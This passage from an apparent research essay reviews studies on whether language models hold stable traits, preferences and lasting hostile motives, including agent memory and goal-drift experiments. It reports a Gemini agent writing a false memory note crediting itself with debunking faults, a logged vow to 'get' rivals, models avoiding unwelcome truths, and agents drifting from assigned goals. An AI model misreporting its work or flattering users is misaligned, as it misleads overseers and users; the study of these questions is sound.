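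The models' answers usually varied more when they wrote out their reasoning, even though most of the models became more certain of each token they wrote. Tosato and colleagues explain this by saying that models write different justifications in different runs and so reach different conclusions. The first model, for example, would do this if it called the money game a contest in some sessions but not in others.

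Playing a Buddhist monk also made a model's answers steadier than the default assistant's, while playing a person with schizophrenia made them less steady.

Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour. Their evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because all of the measurements are self-descriptions. They also compare the models with published human norms, which measure how much people differ from each other, not how much one person's answers change when the questions are reordered. Many of the models, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, came out in 2024, so those results describe older systems. The finding about reasoning is more current, since it also held for two Claude models from 2025.

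### What models claim and what they do

A model could describe itself inconsistently and still act consistently, or the reverse. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared the self-ratings of 12 models with their behavior in tasks borrowed from psychology. In one, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over when some carried penalties. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's contrary opinion. The other tasks tested for social bias and for whether the model was honest about its confidence.

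Research on people suggests which traits should go with which behavior. For example, people with more self-control usually take fewer risks. In the models, about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those had the same direction as in people, where chance would give 50%. The largest Qwen model matched the human direction 82% of the time and was the only model clearly above chance.

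A model could have a steady trait without showing these correlations. Psychologists who correlate agreeableness with conduct compare agreeable people with disagreeable ones. For each model, Han and colleagues compared runs that differed only in the system prompt, the amount of randomness and the random draws. A model that was perfectly steady in both its self-ratings and its conduct would show no correlation, because neither would vary. A model may also have traits even if they go together differently from ours.

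Another experiment by Han and colleagues avoids this problem. When told to be agreeable, the models rated themselves as far more agreeable, but the instruction made little or no difference to how often they gave in to the user's opinion. Most of the 12 models date from before 2025 and none were reasoning models, so today's models may not show the same gap between how they describe themselves and how they act.

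Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, tested 24 models for altruism, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models rated their own altruism at an average of 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, which Andric converts to 77.5%. They then made 17 either-or choices, such as whether to relax on a free Saturday or help a neighbour move, and picked the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. The gap is slightly more than one standard deviation (Cohen's d = 1.08), and 18 of the 24 models rated themselves more than five percentage points higher than they scored.

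Andric calls this a "virtue signaling gap", but the two percentages measure different things. Someone who rates her altruism 5.65 out of 7 isn't claiming that she would put others first in 77.5% of hard choices. The "behaviour" was also advice to a friend, which the prompts asked for because models tend to hedge when they choose for themselves. Andric acknowledges that this changes what the test measures. In one scenario, the friend can swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, and telling the friend to wait isn't selfish.

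This study compares models' self-descriptions with their advice, and no model gave up anything of its own. Across the 24 models, the correlation between the two was .36, which was not significant. But with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to .66, and at .66 self-ratings would be quite useful.

### Six requirements for a personality

In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) examine whether models' answers to Big Five tests meet six criteria that psychologists commonly use to define personality traits. They conclude that none is fully met. The table gives their findings and adds whether each criterion is necessary if traits are understood as dispositions.

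| Requirement | What Zierahn and colleagues find | Does a dispositionalist need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal factors produce the answers | Mixed evidence | Yes, but fixed weights may be enough |
| Stability over time | Too little evidence to decide | Yes, for as long as the trait supposedly lasts |
| Consistency across situations | Weak: answers shift with the prompt and the user | Only for broad traits |
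| Differences between individuals | Limited: most models share a flattering profile | No |
| Relevance to behaviour | Mixed evidence | Yes |
| Usefulness as a description | Poor: many test items don't suit models | The trait word must fit, but the test need not |

On internal factors, Zierahn and colleagues take seriously the suggestion that a model's answers may only reflect a probability distribution over words, learned from its training text. This need not trouble a dispositionalist, because the first model's 30% is also a probability that comes from training, and it is still a fact about the model that helps us predict what will happen to the next stranger.

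Psychologists care about differences between individuals because they want to know how people vary. But a model could be agreeable even if every other model were too.

A dispositionalist should care most about the requirement that traits be relevant to behaviour. If a trait is a tendency to act, it is automatically relevant to behaviour, but a questionnaire score may not measure that tendency. The studies of models' self-descriptions give good reason to distrust the scores, and so to measure conduct directly.

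The conclusions of Zierahn and colleagues are therefore more about the tests than about traits. They aren't independent support for the studies above, since Zierahn and colleagues cite the work of both Tosato and Han as evidence. They allow that models may have their own kinds of stable characteristics, such as how strictly a model follows instructions. None of the six requirements specifically concerns desires, so a model could meet them all without telling us anything about its motives.

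### Choosing a task and then doing it

Choices are better evidence of motives than questionnaire answers are. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models from ten companies a series of choices between two tasks. The model named its choice on the first line and then had to start on that task. This measures the model's own conduct without asking it to play a character or describe itself.

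In the first experiment, each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 numbers to Roman numerals. Three kinds of task were tedious and three were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Wang and colleagues found that, among tasks that needed equally long answers, most models chose the short version more often when the task was tedious. The difference was generally larger in more capable models.

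The second experiment used 200 questions in ten categories, nine of them from the website Quora, and each model compared 900 pairs. The researchers converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The most-liked category typically led the least-liked by over 600 points, so a model would choose it about 97% of the time. In a larger set of questions, those with an honest answer that the asker probably wouldn't welcome scored 310 points lower than otherwise similar questions, so a model would pick them only about 14% of the time.

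In the third experiment, the models chose between professional tasks from GDPval, a collection covering 44 occupations. They tended to favour scientific and technical work and avoid real estate. The software cut off their work after 300 tokens to save money, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

These choices look much steadier than the questionnaire answers. The models also tended to agree about which categories of question they preferred, with a typical correlation of .79 between two models' scores. More capable models were less likely to choose in circles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), but some of the circles came from models that favoured whichever option was in a particular position. Without the most biased models, the trend remained for the Quora questions (r = −.60, though it was weaker by another measure) but was no longer clear for professional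 work (r = −.25, p = .42). Language models labelled the questions, so a preference may be caused by something that tends to go with the label rather than what the label describes.

Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose, and their study clearly found preferences in that sense. They take no position on whether models experience anything. Whether the model has motives for these preferences is less clear. It may avoid unwelcome truths because it is trying not to upset anyone, as their term "covert sycophancy" suggests, or it may have learned to avoid questions that raise such truths without having that aim.

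The tenth category, "leisure" questions, raises the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues first let models write whatever they liked, and 336 of the 400 essays were contemplative. They then had a language model write questions that would call for essays like these. Nearly every model liked these questions best. The models may want to write such essays, or they may pick the question whose answer they were already most likely to write. The models also preferred well-written questions, so they may have liked these partly because a language model wrote them.

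Having to do the task she chooses matters to a person because picking the dull one means an hour of boredom. Requiring a model to do its chosen task makes its choice more informative only if the model also has some reason to care which task it does.

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, built a virtual house with four rooms of letters for models from one company, Anthropic. One room held letters on topics the model had earlier said it liked, and the others held coding problems, repetitive chores and insults. After a tour, the model could move freely, and in some sessions the researchers added costs and rewards. They found reliable correlations between what the models said they liked and where they went, though these were stronger in some models and conditions than in others.

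The program gave the model a record of its earlier moves at every step, so an aim could guide a series of choices within one session. But what the model gave up to enter a room was hypothetical. It lost nothing it could have used elsewhere, much like the first model when it gave up 5 points.

### Do preferred outcomes work as incentives?

People usually try harder when effort would bring about something they want. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven language models do the same. They first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of different numbers of people from different countries, and worked out a ranking from its answers. The rankings were very orderly and predicted 94% of the choices that the researchers had set aside.

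The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promised outcome. The researchers also tested three other changes to the prompt, to check that the models could write better or worse entries and that the judges would notice the difference.

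| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the changed version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| An added plea for maximum effort | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class writer" instead of "a skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

No model did clearly better on any of the four tasks when offered an outcome it preferred, whereas the plea for effort worked in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. The study can't exclude a very small effect, but the upper end of the interval is an average of only about four percentage points above chance. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an online summary of the same work, reports that even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives didn't improve the writing compared with no prize.

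This result is evidence against the model wanting the pandas saved, even on Stalnaker's account, which treats wanting something as only a disposition to pursue it. A model that believed the prompt, wanted the pandas saved and could write a better essay should have written it. It seems a model can steadily choose an outcome when asked without tending to work for it.

One reader of the summary objected that the models may not have believed the prompt. The reply was that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion, and that harmful outcomes presented in the same kind of prompt did affect the writing. The instructions also told the models to focus solely on the essay topic, which an obedient model might take as a reason to ignore the prize. The effect of the harmful outcomes is some evidence against this too, though a shocking prize may be harder to ignore than a pleasant one.

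More importantly, nobody ran the experiment on people. Someone who would rather save pandas than cockroaches might still write equally good essays for both, because she takes pride in her work or finds it hard to write better on demand. Without a human comparison, we don't know how large an effect an ordinary desire would have in this test.

The harmful outcomes, which included funding for biological weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, are the most direct test of spite. A model that wanted people to suffer should write better when winning would hurt them, but on average these models wrote worse. The researchers also removed outright refusals before the comparison, so the 40.5% figure leaves out the models' strongest resistance. We can't tell whether the models held back on purpose or the alarming text disrupted their writing, but neither explanation suggests a wish to harm.

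### Paying to punish

In the money game, the first model pays to hurt a stranger who has done nothing. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) studied a similar choice about strangers who may have done something wrong. One player, the divider, splits 30 points with another, either equally or in the divider's favour. An observer with 10 points can then pay between 0 and 9 of them to wipe out the divider's earnings. Every round has new players, so the observer gains nothing from deterring unfair splits.

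Liu and colleagues compared 1,017 people with 4,068 simulated ones. They gave four models 1,017 characters each to play, and every character had the age, gender and psychological test scores of a real participant. The study therefore measures how the models portray people, and only indirectly how the models act by default. When the researchers ran the models without these characters, the models' patterns of emotion and punishment were less like those of people.

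The simulated people punished more than the real ones. Their odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds with the model o3-mini and 45 times with DeepSeek-R1. They also paid less attention to the price. People punished more as the split became more unfair, whereas the simulated people mostly accepted an equal split and then punished nearly every unequal one, even 16 to 14. (The oldest model, GPT-3.5, punished more when it cost more, but that is now a historical curiosity.)

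Punishing a 16–14 split leaves the divider with nothing and the other player with 14, which is far more unequal than the original split. This may not show vindictiveness, because the game offered no milder punishment. The points were also worth money only to the human players, and a model that loses no money by punishing may apply a rule such as "punish unfairness" more strictly than a person who has to pay for it.

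The equal splits are a better test of spite, because the observer could punish a divider who had behaved fairly, sometimes at no cost. The simulated people mostly chose not to. Whatever made them punish other splits so readily depended on the divider having done something wrong.

Liu and colleagues think something like anger led the models to punish unfair splits. The models rated how they felt about each split from −100 to 100, and they punished unfair splits more when their ratings were lower. This link was much stronger in o3-mini (r = −.73) than in people (r = −.19). Punishment fell when the researchers stopped asking about feelings, which they take as evidence that an emotional state causes the decision.

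It does show that asking about feelings affects the decision. But a model that has just written "−70" about a split has that number in its context when it decides, and punishing is the choice that fits the number. The written report may be enough to cause the punishment, even if there was no earlier state for it to report. If there is such a state, it arises from one unfair split and need not last until the next round.

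### Reading malice in someone else

A model might also have a hostile motive and not report it. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) developed a way to compare what a model reports with what its activations contain, but applied it to a fictional character's malice rather than the model's own. In the story, a doctor called Bauer learns that a colleague is cheating an insurer, and either reports him or stays silent. The model Gemma 4 12B, answering as a simulated survey respondent, rated how far Bauer acted from duty, concern for others, self-interest or a wish to harm.

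The researchers trained a probe for each motive, a simple formula that estimates from the model's activations whether that motive is present. Like a persona vector, a probe relies on a direction in the activations. The researchers put the probe's reading and the model's rating on the same scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposite one. The table gives the results when Bauer reported the fraud inside the clinic.

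| Bauer's motive | Reading from the activations | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

The model exaggerated Bauer's virtue, but it didn't seem to be hiding any suspicion of malice. The small difference for the wish to harm could easily be due to chance. When asked to explain a similar whistleblower's conduct in its own words, the model mentioned a wish to harm in at most 1% of its answers, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% of people's. When the story included a reason for a grudge, the model mentioned one in 55% to 93% of its answers.

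These results don't show whether Gemma is malicious, because being quick or slow to suspect malice in others is different from being malicious. A probe can also miss anything that doesn't lie along the direction it measures. The study still matters in practice because researchers often use language models to judge other models' output. Nine other models, including four recent Claude models, were also slower than people to see self-interest or malice in a whistleblower. If an experimenter asked such a model to look for hostile motives in the first model's written reasoning, it might interpret that reasoning too charitably.

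### From steady choice to standing desire

A steady pattern of choice shows that a model has a disposition, and it can also show that the model ranks its options in an orderly way. But given the results on incentives, this isn't enough to conclude that the model has a desire.

We could learn more about the first model by entering it in a writing competition. Suppose that in one version of the prompt a win takes 50 points from an anonymous stranger, and in the other nobody loses anything. Neither version invites the model to harm anyone or includes a "destroy" command that it might use out of habit. If the model wants strangers to lose points, it should write better in the first version.

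Suppose the judges prefer the first model's entry from the harmful version in 60% of pairs, and the second model's in 41%. With 400 independent pairs, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so both results would be far from the 50% expected by chance. The second model would resemble the real models that Zhou and Ackerman tested, while the first would be working harder to make a stranger worse off.

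That would be good evidence of an activated desire, but the experimenter would still have to rule out simpler explanations. The first model might write better whenever a prompt mentions a penalty, so she should include a version in which the points disappear from an account that nobody owns. She should also try one in which the model itself loses 50 points by winning. If the writing improves only when the stranger loses points, the stranger's loss is probably the cause.

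The effect would support a *standing* desire only if it appeared in many fresh sessions, with different tasks, wordings and ways for the stranger to lose. The model should also try to make the stranger lose even when this uses up something it needs for other aims, such as tool calls. A probe for the wish to harm could add to the evidence if its reading rose before the model wrote anything and predicted how good the entry would be.

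If the first model passed all these tests, someone who thinks a desire is a disposition to pursue an outcome would have strong reason to say that, even between sessions, the model wants strangers to lose. The results would not persuade someone who thinks wanting also requires feeling.

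## What changes when an agent has memory and long-running goals?

A stateless model that meets Robin twice starts over each time, unless someone tells it what happened. An agent with memory can keep its own record. At the end of session 12 of the money game, the model might write a note that Robin destroyed 50 of its points for no reason, and a program saves the note in a file. When Robin comes back in session 13, the program searches the file for Robin's name and copies the note into the context window along with the rules.

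An agent's memory can fail because the model doesn't write the note, the search doesn't find it, or the note doesn't affect what the model does. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions a food allergy in one session and asks for help with meal planning four sessions later. Even if the allergy is stored, it may not affect the advice unless the user mentions it again.

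### What each kind of record adds

Notes describe what happened, a goal file describes what the agent is supposed to achieve, and a persona file gives the agent a name and a character. The program may insert the goal and persona files into every session, but it usually searches for the notes that seem relevant. In a very long session, many programs also use compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary so that the rest fits into the context window.

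Real memory files often mix these kinds of text. In the AI Village, a public experiment, agents built on different companies' models work together for months. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* shows the opening of one agent's memory file in November 2026. The file lists the agent's name, its current goal (a live map of the world's AI agents), the titles of its literary works and its two main collaborators, then describes four consecutive failed attempts to change the team's code.

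Such files add something to each of the four things that might persist between sessions.

| What might persist | What a stateless model has | What stored text can add |
|---|---|---|
| The basis of a disposition | The weights | A second part of the basis, which belongs to the whole system |
| A standing desire | Possibly one in the weights | A goal that the program restores in every session, though people dispute whether this is a lasting desire |
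| A motive aimed at one target | Only hostility to targets it read about in training | A name or description by which to identify a new target again |
| Memory of an event | Nothing | A note about the event, which may be false |

Agents have already recorded false notes. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by Kozobarich and Horwitz, independent observers of the Village, describes an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro that kept reporting faults in its software. A staff member told the agents that the Gemini models were prone to mistaking their own errors for software faults. The agent asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the faults, and the volunteer couldn't. In its memory, the agent recorded that it had debunked the faults itself through careful testing, and it left out the staff member. An agent could similarly record an injury that never happened, which would be enough for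 revenge, though not for a long-held grudge.

### The agent that vowed to "get" its rivals

The AI Village also produced what looks like a real case of an agent with a grudge. In the Time article *Why AI Systems Can't Help Developing Personalities*, Pillay (2026) reports that the Gemini 2.5 Pro agent called two competitors, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 4.5, "smug bastards", vowed in its "personal log" to "get them", and then congratulated them in the public chat.

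The same incident is less alarming in Kozobarich and Horwitz's more detailed account. They place the vow in the agent's displayed chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. The agent was falling behind in a competition at the time, so "I'll get them" may only have meant that it would catch up.

Kozobarich and Horwitz also suspect that the agent didn't write the insult. Around that time, the displayed thoughts of both Gemini agents took on a new, relaxed tone, with swearing and the phrase "easy peasy". Some began with remarks about the user wanting the writer "to be Gemini 2.5 today". Kozobarich and Horwitz think a smaller model may have been summarising the agent's real reasoning in its own style. If so, the insult may be better evidence about the summariser than about the agent. They also consider that the agent may have been resentful and used congratulations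 to hide it.

Neither account reports that the agent later did anything to the two rivals. AI Digest's history of the agent's later work describes months of collaboration with another Claude model, Opus 4.8, which edited and published Gemini's serial novels and thousands of its poems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote this history, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes. When other agents asked Gemini for something, it agreed 96% of the time and followed through 88% of the time, over 450 requests. The opening of its memory file mentions collaborators but no rivals.

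So there is no sign that the vow outlasted the competition. A vow in a chain of thought can affect later sessions only if something copies it into storage, and there is no mention of that in either account. A history of the agent's main projects could easily leave out small acts of obstruction, so a better check would be to compare how it treated DeepSeek and Sonnet 4.5 in later sessions with how it treated everyone else.

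The agent's suspicion of its surroundings was much more persistent. Kozobarich and Horwitz describe how it invented names for supposed faults, such as "The Seven Layers of Validation Hell". After the Village's director explained that it was mostly making mistakes, the agent wrote in its memory that these ideas were "flawed constructs". But in AI Digest's history, which runs to November 2026, the agent still suspects sabotage in harmless code changes and blames its tools before checking them.

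This suspicion could come from Gemini's weights, its notes, or both. Some evidence suggests that what an agent reads matters. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that the Claude agents, which have different weights, also gradually came to believe in the faults after reading Gemini's confident messages about them. But the Claude agents didn't come up with the idea themselves, so the weights may matter too.

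### Separating the record from the weights

An experiment could separate the two. Suppose the experimenter has two new models, A and B, each play the money game against Robin in 400 sessions. In only half of each model's sessions, the context window contains a record of Robin destroying 50 of the model's points earlier. The table gives invented rates at which the models destroy Robin's points, with two possible outcomes for B.

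| | With the record | Without the record |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 5% |
| Model B, if it reacts like A | 38% | 4% |
| Model B, if it hardly reacts | 6% | 4% |

If B's rates are 38% and 4%, most of the hostility comes from the record, which adds 35 percentage points to A's rate and 34 to B's. Swapping one model for the other changes the rate by only 1 or 2 points. Moving the file from A to B would therefore transfer nearly all of the hostility. The weights still matter because a model has to be able to react to a record of an injury, but A and B share that ability.

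If B's rates are 6% and 4%, the record matters much only with A's weights, since it adds 35 points to A's rate and 2 to B's. In that case A is disposed to retaliate and B isn't, and the record gives A an occasion to do so. Moving the file to B would not make B hostile.

The most useful figure is the gap between the record's two effects. It is 1 point if B reacts like A and 33 points if B hardly reacts. With 200 sessions for each rate in the table, the standard error of this gap is about 5 points in the first case and 4 in the second, so chance could easily produce the 1-point gap but not the 33-point gap.

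Neither outcome shows that the hostility is aimed at Robin, so the experimenter should also include sessions in which the record is about Robin but the opponent is Sam. If A destroys Sam's points 40% of the time too, reading about an injury makes A hostile to whoever it is playing against. She could also change the victim in the record from the model to another player. If A's rate stays at 40%, A may be punishing bad conduct in general rather than avenging an injury to itself. A neutral record of the same length would show whether extra text alone makes a difference.

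*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that comes close to this design. Each of seven open models played copies of itself in four games where a player could cooperate or protect itself at the others' expense. A game could last up to 500 rounds, and the prompt listed between 0 and 80 of the most recent ones. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the list grew. In a game about trust, for example, Gemma 3 12B cooperated 51.2% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 9.5% when it could see 80.

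Liu and colleagues tested whether longer prompts might just be confusing the models. They kept the list at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which everyone had cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. The weights and the length of the list hadn't changed, so the list's new content must have caused the recovery.

They also changed the weights by training Mistral 7B further on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation in the trust game rose from 34.8% to 100%. This comparison is less clean because each model played copies of itself, so the retrained model also read a record of more cooperative play. To isolate the effect of the weights, both versions would have to read the same fixed record.

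Liu and colleagues' analysis of the models' written reasoning doesn't suggest much vindictiveness, although they call the players with long records "grudge-holders". As the record grew, words such as "trust" and "sustain" became rarer, while words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as common. Refusing to cooperate also protects a player from losing out in these games, so a player can refuse without wishing to harm anyone.

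Memory can also make an agent more cooperative. In a game about contributing to a common fund, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated only 2.9% of the time when it couldn't see any past rounds, and so had no way to return a favour. It always cooperated when it could see one past round.

### Does a stored note carry a motive?

Suppose model A reads the note about Robin in sessions 13, 20 and 31, and destroys Robin's points each time. The agent may have resented Robin ever since session 12, or the model may have formed a new hostile wish each time it read about the injury and lost that wish when the session ended.

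Natangelo's view of memory supports the idea that an agent has separate wishes rather than one that lasts. He argues that what companies call memory is mostly external storage, from which a program puts notes back into the prompt, so the system appears to remember but retains nothing itself.

Zare likewise denies that an external log is enough, and asks whether past events change how the agent evaluates things or only add text to its context. A researcher could test this by giving the agent a history of dealings with someone and then removing the record. If its evaluations had changed, the agent would still treat that person differently. Zare would also test whether the agent can distinguish events it caused from events it only read about. Model A can't pass the first test, because its weights stay fixed and the note is its only record of Robin.

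The natural reply is that people also re-form their desires from stored structure. The man who has wanted his former business partner to fail for ten years isn't thinking about him while he sleeps, but a pattern of connections in his brain presumably lasts through the night. When he reads the partner's name in the morning, those connections produce brain activity that wasn't there a moment earlier. If he still has one desire that has lasted ten years, it seems unfair to deny that the agent can have one just because its stored structure is partly a file. By Alston's definition, the agent has a latent desire, since it is liable to keep forming wishes to harm Robin.

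This reply shows that a motive can last without being active all the time, but not that every stored description of a motive is itself a motive. A biographer's notes may describe a lifelong hatred without making the biographer hate anyone. The file works like the man's brain only if the agent treats the motive described in it as its own and acts on it, which agents don't always do.

In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated a failure of this kind in Paul, a personal assistant that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5. After a series of automatic checks, Paul's user sent an ordinary greeting, and the agent replied as though Paul were someone else. Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repeated checks had worn the persona away, but couldn't reproduce the failure by repeating them. The failure occurred because the software sent the description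 of Paul only at the start of a session. After that, the agent could still read the whole conversation, including what it had said as Paul, but its system prompt no longer included the instruction to be Paul.

When Fraile Navarro recreated this fault, the agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions, for example by not recognising that the user was talking to it. It failed in none of the 20 sessions in which the program supplied the description on every turn. Restoring the description just before the user's message prevented the failure in 10 of 10 sessions. Some agents without the description went back to chatting normally after the user contradicted them, but only 1 of 18 such agents answered as Paul when asked who was speaking, compared with 17 of 17 agents whose description had never gone missing.

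If Paul had written in that conversation that he meant to get even with someone, the agent might have read this as a fact about Paul and done nothing. So a record of a motive can remain in the context window without being anyone's present motive. But the agent didn't always stop being Paul when it lost the description. When it had just had a long personal conversation with a human, it remained Paul in all 20 sessions. These results come from one model, so others may behave differently.

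Suppose the program always supplies the note about Robin, and the model always treats it as its own history and acts on it. The reply about people is now much stronger, and the main remaining dispute is over what counts as the agent. If the agent is the model alone, leaving out the note is a fair test, and the agent fails it. But if the agent also includes the files and the program that reads them, leaving out the note removes part of the agent. The test is then like asking whether the man would still resent his partner after a surgeon had cut the connections that store the resentment.

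The second way of counting seems better for a system that always runs with its files, since nobody uses the model without them. On this view, the resentment is unusually easy to remove, because deleting one line would end it, but that doesn't show that the resentment wasn't there before.

Zare's demand is still useful, because a note can affect an agent's behavior narrowly or widely. Suppose Robin makes an ambiguous move and is also the best qualified partner for an unrelated task. If the agent reads the move as an attack and chooses a worse partner, it has changed how it evaluates Robin, at least while the note is in its context. If the note's only effect is that the agent destroys Robin's points when the game offers that option, the agent has changed much less, and it is harder to say that it holds a grudge.

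### When does a goal persist?

So far the note has described an injury, but a goal file can state an aim directly. Natangelo's Narrative Continuity Test includes a standard for deciding whether a system keeps such an aim. The test has five requirements for an AI system to remain the same conversational partner over time. The system has to keep important facts and recall them when relevant, persist in its goals, correct its own errors, keep its views and style steady, and stay in its role. Natangelo thinks each requirement is necessary and none is enough without the others.

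To meet the requirement on goals, a system must do the following:

- It keeps its declared objectives across changes of topic and session until it achieves them or explicitly revises them.
- It puts accuracy and safety ahead of pleasing the user when they conflict.
- It acknowledges when it has to change or drop an objective, and records the change as a new commitment.

The condition about accuracy and safety concerns which goals a good assistant should favour, so it doesn't help decide whether a hostile motive has lasted. An agent could keep trying to hurt Robin for a year while flattering every user. The condition about acknowledging changes is stricter than what we ask of people, whose grudges often fade without their noticing. The remaining condition, keeping an objective across sessions, is close to what persistent motivation means here, but it covers only *declared* objectives, and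 an agent that wanted to hurt Robin might never declare it.

Natangelo's Narrative Continuity Test is a conceptual framework without procedures or pass marks. He predicts that larger models and longer context windows alone won't meet its requirements, because systems that rebuild their context at every step lack the right structure.

### Keeping a goal over many steps

Arike and colleagues, in *Technical Report* (2025), measured "goal drift", or how far an agent departs from the goal it was given, over more than 100,000 tokens of context. All the agents they evaluated tended to drift more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and something in the environment pushed them towards a different goal. The researchers also found evidence that agents fall back on repeating patterns as their context fills up.

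*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that more recent models drift less in the same simulated stock market. Each agent had a system prompt instructing it to maximise a fund's profit, but it also received news and stakeholder messages urging it to reduce emissions. The drift score runs from 0 to 1. For a fully invested fund, it is the share of money in stocks that don't serve the assigned goal, so a fund with 20% in green stocks would score 0.2. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, stayed at zero apart from small fluctuations.

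Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 steps. The system prompt still gave profit as the goal, but the record in the context window showed an agent pursuing something else. Over the next 10 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Some models seemed to identify the right goal but pursued it badly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to pursuing profit, and in a longer variant only GPT-5.1 did.

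A model with the same weights and the same stated goal can act differently when its recorded history changes. For an agent with memory, the goal file is only one of the texts it reads. If its stored history shows it doing something else, it may follow the history instead of the goal.

In another experiment, each model continued its own record. After it had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal over the next 10 steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Sonnet 4.5 usually switched too when it could reason in writing first.

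The models that carried on may still have wanted profit, or they may have been continuing the pattern of their earlier trades. If they still wanted profit, only the record of their earlier steps could have preserved that goal, because the weights hadn't changed and the instruction to seek profit was gone. That would support the idea that a record can carry something like a goal. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could change the market so that the old kind of trade no longer made a profit. A model that wanted profit would look for a different trade, while one that was repeating itself would not.

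Each of these stock-market results comes from ten runs. When Menon and colleagues tried a similar test in a simulated emergency room, an inherited record had quite a different effect, so we can't assume that a model that keeps its goal in one setting will keep it in another.

### Keeping a character over many steps

Traits, like goals, can drift. Zare reports that in 2024 Kovač and colleagues found that models' rankings of their values became less stable as conversations grew longer. Researchers have since studied much longer runs of real work.

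For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 sessions in which people used AI agents, mostly to write software. Their main comparison of 23 models used one session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. They copied the conversation at 12 points, asked each copy questions such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and then discarded it so the questions couldn't affect the session. Another model rated how closely the answers matched a standard assistant's manner, on a scale from 0 to 3. As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless text of the same length.

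For 17 of the 23 models, the rating was at least 0.30 points lower after the real work than after the meaningless text. In a fresh chat, a model might say it has no preferences, but after hours of coding it might say it prefers Python. The model describes itself differently, but this doesn't show that it has become kinder or crueller.

The change was usually present at the first measurement and didn't grow steadily afterwards. Compaction didn't reliably remove it. Parts of the session in shuffled order, or text from a different session, had a similar effect. Many models seem to behave differently after reading any long stretch of real work, so this drift doesn't look like a character that an agent gradually forms through its own experiences.

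A program can reduce drift by repeating the description of the character. *AI YOU Town* (2026) tested this in Werewolf, a game of accusation and persuasion. Seven agents with different target levels of the Big Five traits played for 100 turns. Regularly refreshing a stored summary of each character reduced drift in three of the four models, compared with describing the character once and keeping the full conversation. The drift score for GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.036 to 0.008, while Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted very little either way (0.013 without refreshing and 0.015 with it).

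If an agent seems consistently spiteful for months, the consistency might therefore come from its weights or from a program that keeps giving it a description of its own character. To tell which, researchers need to save the text the program inserts at each step along with a record of the agent's conduct, because the visible conversation isn't enough, as Paul's user discovered.

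## What can be predicted from a trait with no lasting motive behind it?

A company that wants to let a language model deal with a million strangers will care more about what the model will do than about whether "spiteful" is the right word for it. If the company knows only that the model destroys points at a certain rate, it can expect about the same rate in similar sessions. A motive would justify further predictions, and a motive that lasts across sessions would justify the most.

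| Question | Bare tendency | Wish that lasts one session | Motive that lasts across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often will the model do harm in similar conditions? | At about the measured rate | At about the measured rate | At about the measured rate, unless it is waiting for a better chance |
| What if its usual means stops working? | It repeats the failed move or does no harm | It tries another means before the session ends | It tries another means, perhaps in a later session |
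| Will it give up a small chance to harm for a bigger one? | No reason to expect it | Only if the bigger chance comes in the same session | Yes, even if the bigger chance comes later |
| Will it spread its efforts over several sessions? | Only by coincidence | Only by coincidence | Yes, if something keeps track of its progress |

The answers to the first question are almost identical, so counting acts can't show which description is true.

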